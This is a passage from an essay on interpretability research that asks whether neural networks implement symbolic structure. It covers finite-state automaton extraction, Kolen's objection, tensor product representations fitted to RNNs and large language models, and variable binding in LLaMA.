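C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted machines in this general way in 1992, as did Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. In a second-order network, weights apply to products of hidden activities and inputs, which makes it easier to represent a table of states and symbols. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports comparable results with ordinary connections. Its networks were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. This suggests they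 had learned something like a machine rather than a list of strings.

### Kolen's objection

Grouping hidden vectors assumes that the network has a small number of states. John Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1994), objected that the extracted state machine may come from how the observer divides a continuous space. Two states of a machine are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby vectors don't necessarily meet this condition, because tiny differences between them can grow.

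One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. An observer records only which part of the range the number is in. Kolen divided the range into thirds, but one could equally divide it into halves:

| Division | Current group | Possible next groups |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | lower | lower, upper |
| Halves | upper | lower, upper |
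| Thirds | bottom | bottom, middle |
| Thirds | middle | bottom, top |
| Thirds | top | middle, top |

If the observer divides the values into halves, the result is a two-state machine in which each state can be followed by itself or the other. Dividing them into thirds gives a three-state machine in which the top state never directly follows the bottom one. Both machines describe the process accurately, and both appear random, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller groups only postpone the problem. For example, 0.100 and 0.101 become 0.600 and 0.856 after eight steps. Kolen found similar behaviour in a recurrent network with three units, where a thousand almost identical starting points spread through the whole region the network could reach within 50 steps.

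The division can even change the type of machine the observer infers. Kolen imagines someone watching a dot on a spinning wheel and noting at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. Wheels of different speeds produce runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of almost the same length, and only a machine that can count can recognize all such sequences. If the observer adds a central region, the same wheels produce three runs of almost equal length, which require an even more powerful machine.

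### Replies to the objection

Some early replies changed the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous activations with a step function. Das and Mozer assumed that the network's state is a discrete state plus noise, and built a clustering procedure into training. Kolen noted that such methods bias training towards discrete states. Finding discrete states in these networks is therefore weak evidence that ordinary networks have them.

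Another possible reply, that real measurements have limited precision, doesn't answer Kolen, because even a coarse measurement can divide a range into halves or thirds. Limited precision does rule out the case Fields describes in *Consequences of nonclassical measurement for the algorithmic description of continuous dynamical systems*, where an observer with unlimited precision could interpret a continuous system as carrying out any computation.

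A better reply is that a trained network, unlike the wheel, has outputs that the observer doesn't choose. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used these outputs to decide which states to separate. Its method is based on L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, found by having the network classify the string. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, which string it misclassifies.

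Weiss and colleagues can't get the answer to the second question directly from the network, so they compare the proposed machine with a rough grouping of the network's hidden vectors, which starts with all of them in one group. When the machine and the grouping disagree about a string, the network classifies it. If the machine was wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the grouping was wrong, the method splits a group in two and repeats the comparison. Two states of the final machine remain separate only if some continuation leads the network to classify them differently, which is Kolen's criterion.

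The method recovered the correct machine for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. An older method, which divides each hidden unit's range into equal intervals, often produced machines with over 60,000 states from the same networks. In a network with 50 hidden units, even two intervals per unit give more than a quadrillion combinations of intervals.

The counterexamples also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but it wrongly accepted "25.net". The method couldn't find a good machine for this network within its time limit.

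However, this reply doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. The final machine summarizes the network's answers, and the hidden vectors serve only to find counterexamples. Two networks that give the same answers by different methods, like the two skull networks, should therefore lead to the same machine. Weiss and colleagues avoid an arbitrary division by describing only the function that the network computes.

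### State machines and transformers

State machines are harder to extract from transformers, because at each position a transformer can use information from all the earlier ones instead of passing a single hidden vector from one symbol to the next. Researchers can still apply L\*, since it needs only the network's answers, and Llarena reports that Adriaensen and Maene did so in 2024. Llarena also examined the insides of small networks, some trained and some constructed by hand. The hidden vectors of recurrent networks moved between regions that matched a machine's states. Feedforward networks, including transformers, instead counted the 0s and 1s and converted the counts into an answer.

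Transformers seem to learn some state machines better than others. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on three formal languages and a probe for reading the state of the matching machine from their hidden vectors. For two of the languages, the states were clearly separate and the transformer's predictions were perfect. For the third, the states were mixed together and the best accuracy was 98.3 percent. Of the three machines, only the one for this third language can return to a state it has left.

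*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that the idealized transformers it studies behave like machines that never return to a state they have left. The parity machine switches between its two states at every 1, so no such one-way machine can compute parity for strings of every length.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examines a model that combines a long series of rearrangements of five objects and writes the result so far after each one. By replacing activity inside the model with activity from other runs, the researchers found that the computation happens mainly in the layers that process each position separately, and that almost the same components are used at every step. This looks much more like a finite-state machine, with the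 current state in the written text and the table of transitions in the layers.

Recovering the right transitions from hidden vectors doesn't show that training created them. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with a random process that moves between four hidden states and produces one of six symbols at each step. Small transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as possible. The study then sorted their hidden vectors into four groups and compared the transitions between groups with the true ones. A score of 0 is a perfect match:

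| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, the state machine extracted from a transformer with random weights was almost as good as the one extracted from a trained transformer. The grouping had mostly picked up structure already in the input. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case.

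Interventions gave better evidence that the trained networks used the groups. In the clearest case, replacing a hidden vector with the average vector for a chosen state reduced the distance between the network's predictions and the correct ones for that state from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised the distance to 0.938. These were two-layer networks with five runs per condition, so the result may not hold for large language models. But an untrained control is easy to run, and it would have made the older extraction studies more convincing.

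### A network that counts

Some languages are too hard for any finite-state machine to recognize. One contains the strings *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, with any number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A machine with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of *a*s between 0 and 10, so it can't distinguish them when checking the number of *b*s. The usual classical solution adds a counter or a stack, which can grow as needed.

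Paul Rodriguez, Janet Wiles and Jeffrey Elman showed in 1999 that a recurrent network can learn this language by counting up and down. In *Learning to count without a counter* (1995), Wiles and Elman trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol. Once the *b*s begin, a successful network predicts *b* until there are as many *b*s as *a*s, then predicts the start of a new string. Wiles and Elman expected to find a hidden unit whose activity rose or fell steadily with each *a*, but found that both units oscillated.

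In a simplified version, the hidden vector starts at a distance of 1 from a fixed point. Each *a* halves the distance and each *b* doubles it. After *aaa* the distance is 0.125, and three *b*s bring it back through 0.25 and 0.5 to 1, where the network predicts the end of the string. The real hidden vector also jumps from one side of a fixed point to the other at each step, and the *b*s drive it away from a different fixed point than the one the *a*s move it toward. Wiles and Elman compare the process to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

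The *a*s and *b*s cancel only if their rates match. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a forerunner of the 1999 paper, gives the rates for four networks, here without their signs:

| Factor for each *a* | Factor for each *b* | Factor needed to cancel *a* | Longest success (number of *a*s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.637 | 1.536 | 1.57 | 25 |
| 0.710 | 1.455 | 1.409 | 16 |
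| 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 | 8 |
| 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.136 | 7 |

The network that reached 16 had never seen more than 11 *a*s in training. It also predicted the end of *aabaabbb* correctly, although it had trained only on strings with all the *a*s first. These results make it unlikely that the network memorized a list. Each *a* and its matching *b* together increase the distance by about 3 percent. Over 16 pairs, the increase compounds to about 66 percent, which probably explains why the network fails on longer strings.

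Training did not reliably produce this solution. After two million inputs, 4 of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks could handle 12 *a*s, and one reached 18. After three million inputs, none got beyond 11. But Wiles and Elman extended one network's range to 85 by making small changes to its recurrent weights by hand.

The counting network is a good example of what limitivism predicts. "Count up, then count down" describes most of its behaviour, and the numerical rates explain where that description fails. A classical stack machine keeps its memory separate from its control state, but this network holds both in a single hidden vector. However, the task is a poor test of Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, because a count is not a complex expression built from simpler ones.

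Because a computer stores every activation with limited precision, the counting network is strictly a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, as is every ordinary computer. But a table of all those states would hide the simple relationship between the two rates.

Extraction can hide such a relationship too. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on strings of letters with balanced parentheses, another language that requires counting. L\* produced a series of finite-state machines, each correct only to a certain depth of nesting, and each counterexample added one level. The deepest of these were correct to a depth of 8, and the final machines agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. If the networks were counting, which Weiss and colleagues didn't check, the extraction represented one mechanism as separate states, one for each value of the count.

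## Fitting symbolic structures to hidden vectors

The counting network had to store only one number, but a network that reads "cats chase dogs" has to store three words and which animal does the chasing, often in a single list of numbers. How it stores this information is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition, that complex representations contain simpler ones in a definite arrangement.

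### Why adding word vectors loses order

Many methods of reading networks assume that each concept has its own vector and that a hidden vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But a sum doesn't depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. A network needs some way to record which pieces of information go together, such as a word and its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

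One solution is to give a word a different vector in each position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, so that the two sentences have different sums. But this is much like the John-as-subject scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. The network would need a vector for every word in every position, and the vector for cats-as-subject need not resemble the one for cats-as-object, so learning one wouldn't help with the other.

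Smolensky's tensor product representations always use the same operation to combine a vector for a word and a vector for its position into one vector for the pair. He calls the word the filler and the position the role.

### A two-letter example

The tensor product of a filler vector *f* and a role vector *r*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, is a table of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of *f* times the *j*th number of *r*. The sum of these tables, one for each filler and its role, represents the whole structure.

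As a made-up example, suppose the letters A and C have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊗ first | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A ⊗ second | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum for "CA" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Sum for "AC" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

Simply adding the two letters gives (4, 3) in either order, and 4 and 3 are also the first numbers in the rows of both sums. The second numbers change sign when the letters swap places, so they record the order.

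Recovering a filler from its role is called unbinding. We find the first letter of "CA" by multiplying each row of the sum by the role vector for "first", adding the products and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector. The top row gives (4 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 3 and the bottom row gives (3 × 1 − 1 × 1)/2 = 1. The result is (3, 1), which is C. The same calculation with the vector for "second" gives (1, 2), which is A.

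The calculation is this simple because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the other letter's contribution cancels out. Unbinding can still be exact when role vectors are not at right angles, using different multipliers, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, unbinding is only approximate, though it can still be very accurate.

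A real network's hidden vector is unlikely to be such a table written out row by row. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a further step:

hidden vector = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

Σ is the sum over all filler-role pairs, *W* is a table of weights that turns this sum into a vector of the right length, and *b* is a vector of constants. *W* can reorder, stretch and mix the numbers. A network's next layer of weights can undo these changes, so they make little difference to what the network can do with the vector, but they hide the pattern from a person reading the numbers.

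### Testing a trained network

Smolensky proposed this as a way to design a network. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary networks learn anything like it. Their method, now called DISCOVER, has four steps.

1. Choose a role scheme, meaning a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
2. Run many inputs through the trained network and record its hidden vectors. Then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the equation produces vectors as close as possible to the recorded ones.
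3. For new inputs, replace the network's own vector with the one from the equation, and let the rest of the network produce its output without any retraining.
4. Count how often the entire output is correct.

The third step makes this more demanding than a probe, because the equation has to supply everything the rest of the network uses, while a probe picks out one property and ignores everything else in the vector.

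McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on lists of letters. For the list R, O, S, E they assign these roles:

| Scheme | R | O | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Wickelroles | between start and O | between R and S | between O and E | between S and end |
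| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The equation can easily fail. With left-to-right roles, it requires the vector for "CAT" minus the vector for "CO" plus the vector for "BO" to equal the vector for "BAT", because the terms for "C" and "O" cancel. The design of a standard network doesn't force its hidden vectors to satisfy such equations.

### Lists of letters and digits

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so R, O, S, E becomes R, E, O, S. They used four architectures: a feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer has a separate vector for each letter, but in the bottleneck version only the vector at the first position reaches the part that produces the output, so that vector must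 hold the whole list.

They trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, and nearly all the outputs were correct. They then fitted all five role schemes to each network, for 600 fits in total. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy after substitution was above 0.99 for 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists, at 0.973.

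The 2018 experiments, which used recurrent networks and lists of digits, show how much the choice of roles matters. Each figure is the average accuracy for five networks after substitution:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
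| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Bag-of-words controls for the possibility that the networks store no order. It gives every element the same role, so it just adds up the digits' vectors. It had to fail on the first three tasks, since a network can't reverse a list without information about its order. Sorting is more informative because the order of the input doesn't matter there. Bag-of-words does almost as well as the other schemes on that task, so the method doesn't find order in every network.

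Wickelroles help test whether fits improve simply because the equation has more numbers to adjust. Each role consists of an element's two neighbours, much as in the coding that Rumelhart and McClelland gave their past-tense network. With letters, there are 729 such roles but only 21 bidirectional ones, so Wickelroles should fit better if flexibility is the explanation. They fit worse than bidirectional roles at copying, reversing and interleaving in all four architectures. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a few lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, have the same Wickelroles. It is fairer to compare the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes, which have the same number of roles and both identify every list. On reversal, one scores 0.06 and the other 0.99.

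The success of bidirectional roles is less impressive than it looks, because this scheme gives the second letter of a three-letter list a different role from the second letter of a five-letter list. A network could therefore use an unrelated code for each length and still pass the test. The copying networks of 2018 probably didn't do this, since left-to-right roles, which ignore length, worked 87 percent of the time, but there is no similar evidence for the interleaving networks.

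In 2018 McCoy and colleagues also tested recurrent networks that read and wrote each list in both directions, and none of the schemes they tried fit these networks. The networks copied only 83 percent of lists correctly, so they may have had no reliable code for order. Alternatively, they may have used a code that the researchers didn't try.

### Roles that nobody supplied

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) addressed the problem of untried schemes by using a second network to assign the roles. It analysed a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, an artificial task in which commands such as "jump opposite left" become sequences of actions (turn left, turn left, jump). The recurrent network answered 98.47 percent of test commands correctly. The best hand-made scheme, Wickelroles, kept 44 percent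 of outputs correct. The role-learning network, which could assign any of 50 unlabelled roles, kept 94.83 percent correct.

Soulos and colleagues then worked out what the roles meant. Role 30 marked only the word "and". Role 17 appeared only in commands containing "after", and usually marked that word. In those commands, role 8 marked the last word before "after" and role 46 the last word of the whole command. The last word matters because "twice" or "thrice" comes there. The researchers wrote rules that predicted every role correctly for 98.7 percent of test commands.

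These roles are more like a set of convenient places to look up information than like a grammar. The rest of the network can determine how many parts the command has from whether role 30 or 17 is present, then check roles 8 and 46 for repetitions. This order is a guess, since the method doesn't trace the network's processing.

The learned roles also weren't entirely discrete, unlike those in a classical program. The 94.83 percent accuracy came from letting each word take a blend of several roles, so that a word could be mostly in one position and slightly in another. When Soulos and colleagues allowed only the strongest role for each word, accuracy fell to about 82 percent, and it recovered to 92.44 percent only after they fitted new vectors to the single roles.

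The method also gave a negative result for most of the four networks that both the 2018 and 2019 papers examined, which turn English sentences into vectors for purposes such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Bag-of-words fitted most of these networks about as well as any other structure tested. Other researchers had already shown that a network can do very well on one of these tasks while ignoring word order, so training put little pressure on the networks to store it. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2018 that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them.

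### Large language models

By 2026, McCoy and colleagues had applied the method to seven large language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. These models compute a vector for every word and punctuation mark at every layer, and each vector can depend only on the text up to and including its position. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a period would summarize the sentence before it.

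To check, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild each sentence from the period's vector alone. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got over 85 percent of lists of three to five nouns exactly right, and usually over 50 percent of sentences with more varied grammar. When they gave the decoder vectors from the equation instead, it did about as well or better with suitable roles.

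For the varied sentences, they compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, which give each word's place in a grammatical diagram. Bidirectional roles fit clearly better, even when the decoder had to produce the diagram itself. So the period seems to store a sentence mainly as a string of words, which has less structure than the tree of phrases linguists usually attribute to a sentence.

These tests couldn't show that the language models use the period's vector, because a newly trained decoder did the reading. McCoy and colleagues therefore turned to GPT-OSS doing tasks of its own. They chose four domains that people have long modelled with symbols:

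- in arithmetic, sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- in logic, choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- in computer code, predicting what a short Python function returns
- in language, making sentences passive, changing their tense or turning them into questions

This time they replaced the vectors at every layer, for every part of the prompt that varied between problems. The best role scheme used positions specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of list x". It also assumed that the vector for each word holds all the earlier words in the problem as well, each with a role that combines its own position with that of the current word. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" would include "spy" with a role meaning roughly "subject noun, within the object noun".

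With these roles, GPT-OSS performed almost as well using the equation's vectors as using its own. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes that stored only the current word did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information from several words. But on the three language tasks, a scheme based on word order did almost as well as the syntactic one.

The replaced vectors describe only the problem. As GPT-OSS writes its answer, it computes new vectors with its own layers. The experiment therefore shows how the model could encode 7 + −6 × 3 but not how it computes the answer, −11.

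### Editing one part of a structure

If a hidden vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, a researcher should be able to replace one pair with another. To change "CAT" to "CAR" in a copying network, the researcher subtracts the equation's vector for T in third place and adds its vector for R in third place. Unlike switching off a unit, this changes every number in the hidden vector slightly. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique, which they called constituent surgery, and showed that a SCAN network's output usually changed as predicted, even after several replacements in a row.

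McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and the output changed as intended in 90.3 percent of cases on average. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 percent of the time. In the Python task, edits to which function the program called worked 95 percent of the time, and edits to which list it received worked 96 percent of the time.

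They could also keep a filler and change its role. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98 percent of cases, and moving a whole relative clause worked in 95.8 percent. Moving the clause is a harder test because its verb may then have to agree with a different noun and change from singular to plural.

Editing only the vectors at the affected word was almost enough to change a filler, but it worked much less well for changing a role. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure over the vectors of many words.

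Word order might still explain the successful moves. In one pair of examples, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place in both sentences:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian |

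The two moves differ grammatically. The first takes the adjective from a phrase describing the subject to the object, and the second takes it from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work equally well on the other. For moves like these in the tense task, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched one never did. The contrast was weakest when McCoy and colleagues moved adjectives toward the front of sentences with relative clauses. There, mismatched edits worked 39 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 98 and 100 percent for matching ones. So GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical position, but perhaps to other things as well.

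These edits are the best evidence so far about Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition, that structure must affect what a system does. They also help answer an objection about the first. A critic could deny that the letters in the two-letter example are parts of the representation, because the 4 in "CA" is 3 from C plus 1 from A, and no number in the table belongs to either letter alone. But if removing "clever" and adding it back in another role makes the model respond as if it had read a different sentence, the word is behaving much like a part.

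### Filler-role pairs outside the fit

The equation can fit a network's vectors well even if the network doesn't combine fillers and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial encoders whose workings they knew. One used a tensor product representation. The other used an unrelated random vector for each filler-role pair, so its vector for C in first place had nothing in common with its vector for C in third place. The equation fitted both very well. It has enough adjustable numbers to store, in effect, a separate vector for each pair.

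They therefore left some pairs out of the fitting. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places but never in third place. If the network builds its vectors from separate letters and positions, the equation can predict the missing combination. The equation failed completely for the encoder with unrelated vectors, which gave it no basis for a prediction.

They compared results with a strict baseline. Suppose a list contains three unfamiliar pairs. The decoder could work out by elimination which three letters and which three places are left, but it would have only one chance in six of matching them all correctly by guessing. With *n* unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1 in *n*!, the number of ways to arrange *n* things.

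As the number of unfamiliar pairs grew, all the letter networks except the transformer that interleaved lists clearly beat this baseline. The middle-layer period vectors from all seven language models did too, and so did GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

Much of this success depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary, which makes the equation less likely to memorize pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested three language models on sentences or lists with five unfamiliar pairs, and in the sets used to tune the penalty, accuracy was 0.00 without it and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty can't reveal a pattern that isn't in the network's vectors. It only favors a simple pattern over an arbitrary one. In arithmetic it raised accuracy on two unfamiliar pairs from 0.08 to 0.43, still below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The excellent fit for arithmetic may therefore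 reflect something closer to a list of separate pairs.

### What kind of structure the equation describes

Because the experimenters choose the roles, they could be finding only structure they imposed. This is less worrying because unsuitable schemes fail. A good fit shows that the equation contains all the information the network needs, but the equation can also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for all 25 sets of GPT-OSS vectors they fitted, one set per layer, although different layers probably hold different information. To find out which distinctions matter, someone would have to remove them one at a time until the output got worse.

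The result also doesn't distinguish tensor products from other ways of binding fillers to roles in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations. The equation can reproduce all the major ones with suitable choices of *W* and the other vectors. This hardly matters for the debate about symbols, since all these methods combine fillers with roles and then add up the results.

A more serious gap concerns phrases within phrases, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition allows to any depth. Tensor product representations can encode them, because a filler or a role can itself be a structure. But the experiments used a fixed list of roles with no internal structure (1,130 roles for making sentences passive). "Adjective describing the subject" and "adjective describing the object" were two separate items on this list. Moving a relative clause meant editing many filler-role pairs, one for each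 word and each affected position. So the experiments don't show that the model represents the clause as a unit.

A short conventional program could do every one of the GPT-OSS tasks perfectly. Most uses of language aren't like this, and networks do better at them than any known symbolic program. Networks may represent an ambiguous joke or a half-finished argument in some other way.

### The case for limitivism

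In one experiment, the decoder was more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the model's own period vectors, although it had trained only on the model's own. Working from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it correctly rebuilt sentences with varied grammar 96 percent of the time with the equation's vectors and 71 percent with the model's.

McCoy and colleagues think that the model's vectors follow the filler-role pattern only roughly. The decoder learned in training to rely on this pattern, so it makes mistakes when a vector departs from it. The equation produces vectors that follow the pattern exactly. They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly realizing them. They also cite the edits. In their view, the 90.3 percent success rate shows that the structure matters, but the failures suggest that the model doesn't treat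 its symbols as a classical program would.

The 25-point gap has other possible explanations. The equation starts from the words of the sentence, so it includes every adjective, even one that GPT-OSS has lost by the time it reaches the period. Part of the gap may therefore come from forgetting, which can also happen in a classical system with a small memory. GPT-OSS also has to predict what comes after the period, so the vector probably contains information unrelated to rebuilding the sentence. Adding such information to an exact symbolic structure could cause the same decoding errors.

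The 90.3 percent figure has a similar weakness. Every edit uses vectors from the fitted equation, which is an approximation. If the experimenters chose slightly wrong roles, some edits would fail even in a network that implemented a symbol system exactly. One could estimate how many failures come from the fit by fitting the equation to a network built to be exactly symbolic, with the same amount of data and the same uncertainty about roles, and counting the failed edits.

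So a defender of implementationalism can accept all these results, but the results don't establish it. Smolensky's standard for implementation concerns how states change, and DISCOVER describes states without tracking how one leads to the next. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather and leaves others to explain how it grew.

These results are worse for eliminativism, which in its strict form implies that a symbolic description should fit a network only by coincidence. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation when one equation can stand in for the vectors of four architectures and several language models, and also predict the effects of edits. An eliminativist could still argue that fillers and roles are only the input to processing that looks nothing like rules, and these experiments don't rule that out.

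The results are also some evidence against the milder view that symbols belong to the function a network computes and not to its algorithm. Representations are part of an algorithm, and in these networks they appear to have symbolic structure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* favoured the milder view but left this possibility open.

### Compositional vectors in networks that generalize poorly

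Networks often mishandle familiar words in new positions, which we would not expect if they built their vectors from separate words and positions. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object.

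The test with unfamiliar pairs doesn't contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs only when fitting the equation. The networks had been trained on all of them.

They suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for combinations that occurred in its training data. Their illustration is word2vec, a system from 2013 that stores one vector for each word. Its inventors reported that the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", comes close to the vector for "queen". (Later researchers questioned how well this works, but the illustration doesn't depend on it.) word2vec is a lookup table, and no part of it calculates the vector for "queen" from the other three. Training on sentences that contain "queen" moves its vector to that position. If the word had never occurred in training, its vector would have stayed at its starting value and would not fit the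 pattern.

Something similar could happen in a network that reads sentences. If the vectors for all the words follow one pattern, the rest of the network can read them all in the same way, so training would adjust the vector for "hedgehog" as a subject until it fitted that pattern. But if "hedgehog" never occurs as an object in the training sentences, training doesn't adjust how the network encodes it in that role. Anyone who examined only familiar sentences would find that every vector fitted the pattern.

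Fodor and Pylyshyn would recognize how word2vec differs from a classical machine, which is regular by design. Word2vec's regularity comes from training and extends only as far as training has taken it. McCoy and colleagues present this as a possibility in principle and leave open whether it applies to more complex networks, which compute their vectors instead of just looking them up.

The failure could also lie in the half of the network that writes the answer. The half that reads the sentence might produce exactly the right vector for hedgehog-as-object, but the writing half has never had to respond to that vector. A fairly small experiment could distinguish these explanations by training a copying network on lists that never have C in third place, fitting the equation to it, and then giving it a list that does. If the network's vector is far from the equation's prediction, the failure is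 in the reading half, and if the vector matches the prediction but the output is still wrong, the failure is in the writing half.

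## How language models bind values to variables

The filler-role equation describes how a network could store which word is the subject of a sentence, but not how the network later looks that word up. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition concerns operations like this lookup. Storing a value under a name and fetching it again are among the simplest such operations in any computer program.

### A test for variables

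A variable in a program is a place that can hold any value. After the lines x = 5 and y = 2, the instruction "add x and y" fetches the two values and adds them, and it would work the same way if x held 9. A network might answer every question about x correctly without such a place. It could have one unit for "x is 5", another for "x is 6" and so on, each with its own connection to the right answer.

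An inspector can check for variables by exchanging parts of the hidden vectors while the network runs.

- **Value:** Replace whatever holds the 5 with what would hold a 7. The network should now answer 7 for x and still answer 2 for y, and the same should work for any other number.
- **Name:** Exchange the labels that tie each number to its variable. The network should now answer 2 for x and 5 for y.
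- **Position:** Exchange the places of the two entries but keep each name with its value. The answers should stay the same.

The network with a unit for each combination of variable and value fails because no part of it represents 5 regardless of which variable holds it. The position test is the easiest to pass by accident, since an exchange that has no effect on the network also leaves the answers unchanged.

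### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made exchanges much like these in LLaMA, a family of language models from that year. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer correctly that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person.

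They hypothesize that the model gives each pair an identifier, a vector that it adds to both the person's vector and the country's vector. To answer a question about Bob, it selects the country with the same identifier. The identifier contains no information about Bob or Thailand, so the same one would work for any person and country in that pair.

For the value test, they replaced the vectors at one country's name with vectors from a different text. The model then gave the new country's capital for that person, and its answer for the other person stayed the same. For the name test, they estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over 500 samples. They could then exchange the identifiers of the two countries by adding this difference to one and subtracting it from the other. The table gives the model's accuracy if the original pairing counts as correct:

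| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| the people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After either exchange alone, the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Making both exchanges cancels the effect, which is hard to explain if the exchanges merely damage the vectors. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

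In the position test, Feng and Steinhardt altered the signals that encode each word's position to swap the two people or the two countries. The answers hardly changed. Countries moved later in the text became slightly more probable, whichever person they belonged to, so the swap did affect the model.

Identifiers also carry over between tasks. On texts with three people and countries, the model was right 71 percent of the time with identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes and 80 percent with identifiers from a task about fruit, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

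This is close to a classical variable, with two qualifications. First, the identifiers lie in a continuous space, unlike a computer's memory addresses, which are either the same or different. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two identifiers close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between two people. Second, they found a question-answering task in which the model bound the two items directly, without identifiers.

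In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later found that binding depends on a part of the hidden vectors that mainly encodes order. The identifier for Bob and Thailand is therefore something like "second pair". This is compatible with the position test, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the words only after the model had assigned their identifiers.

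### Three ways to find an entry

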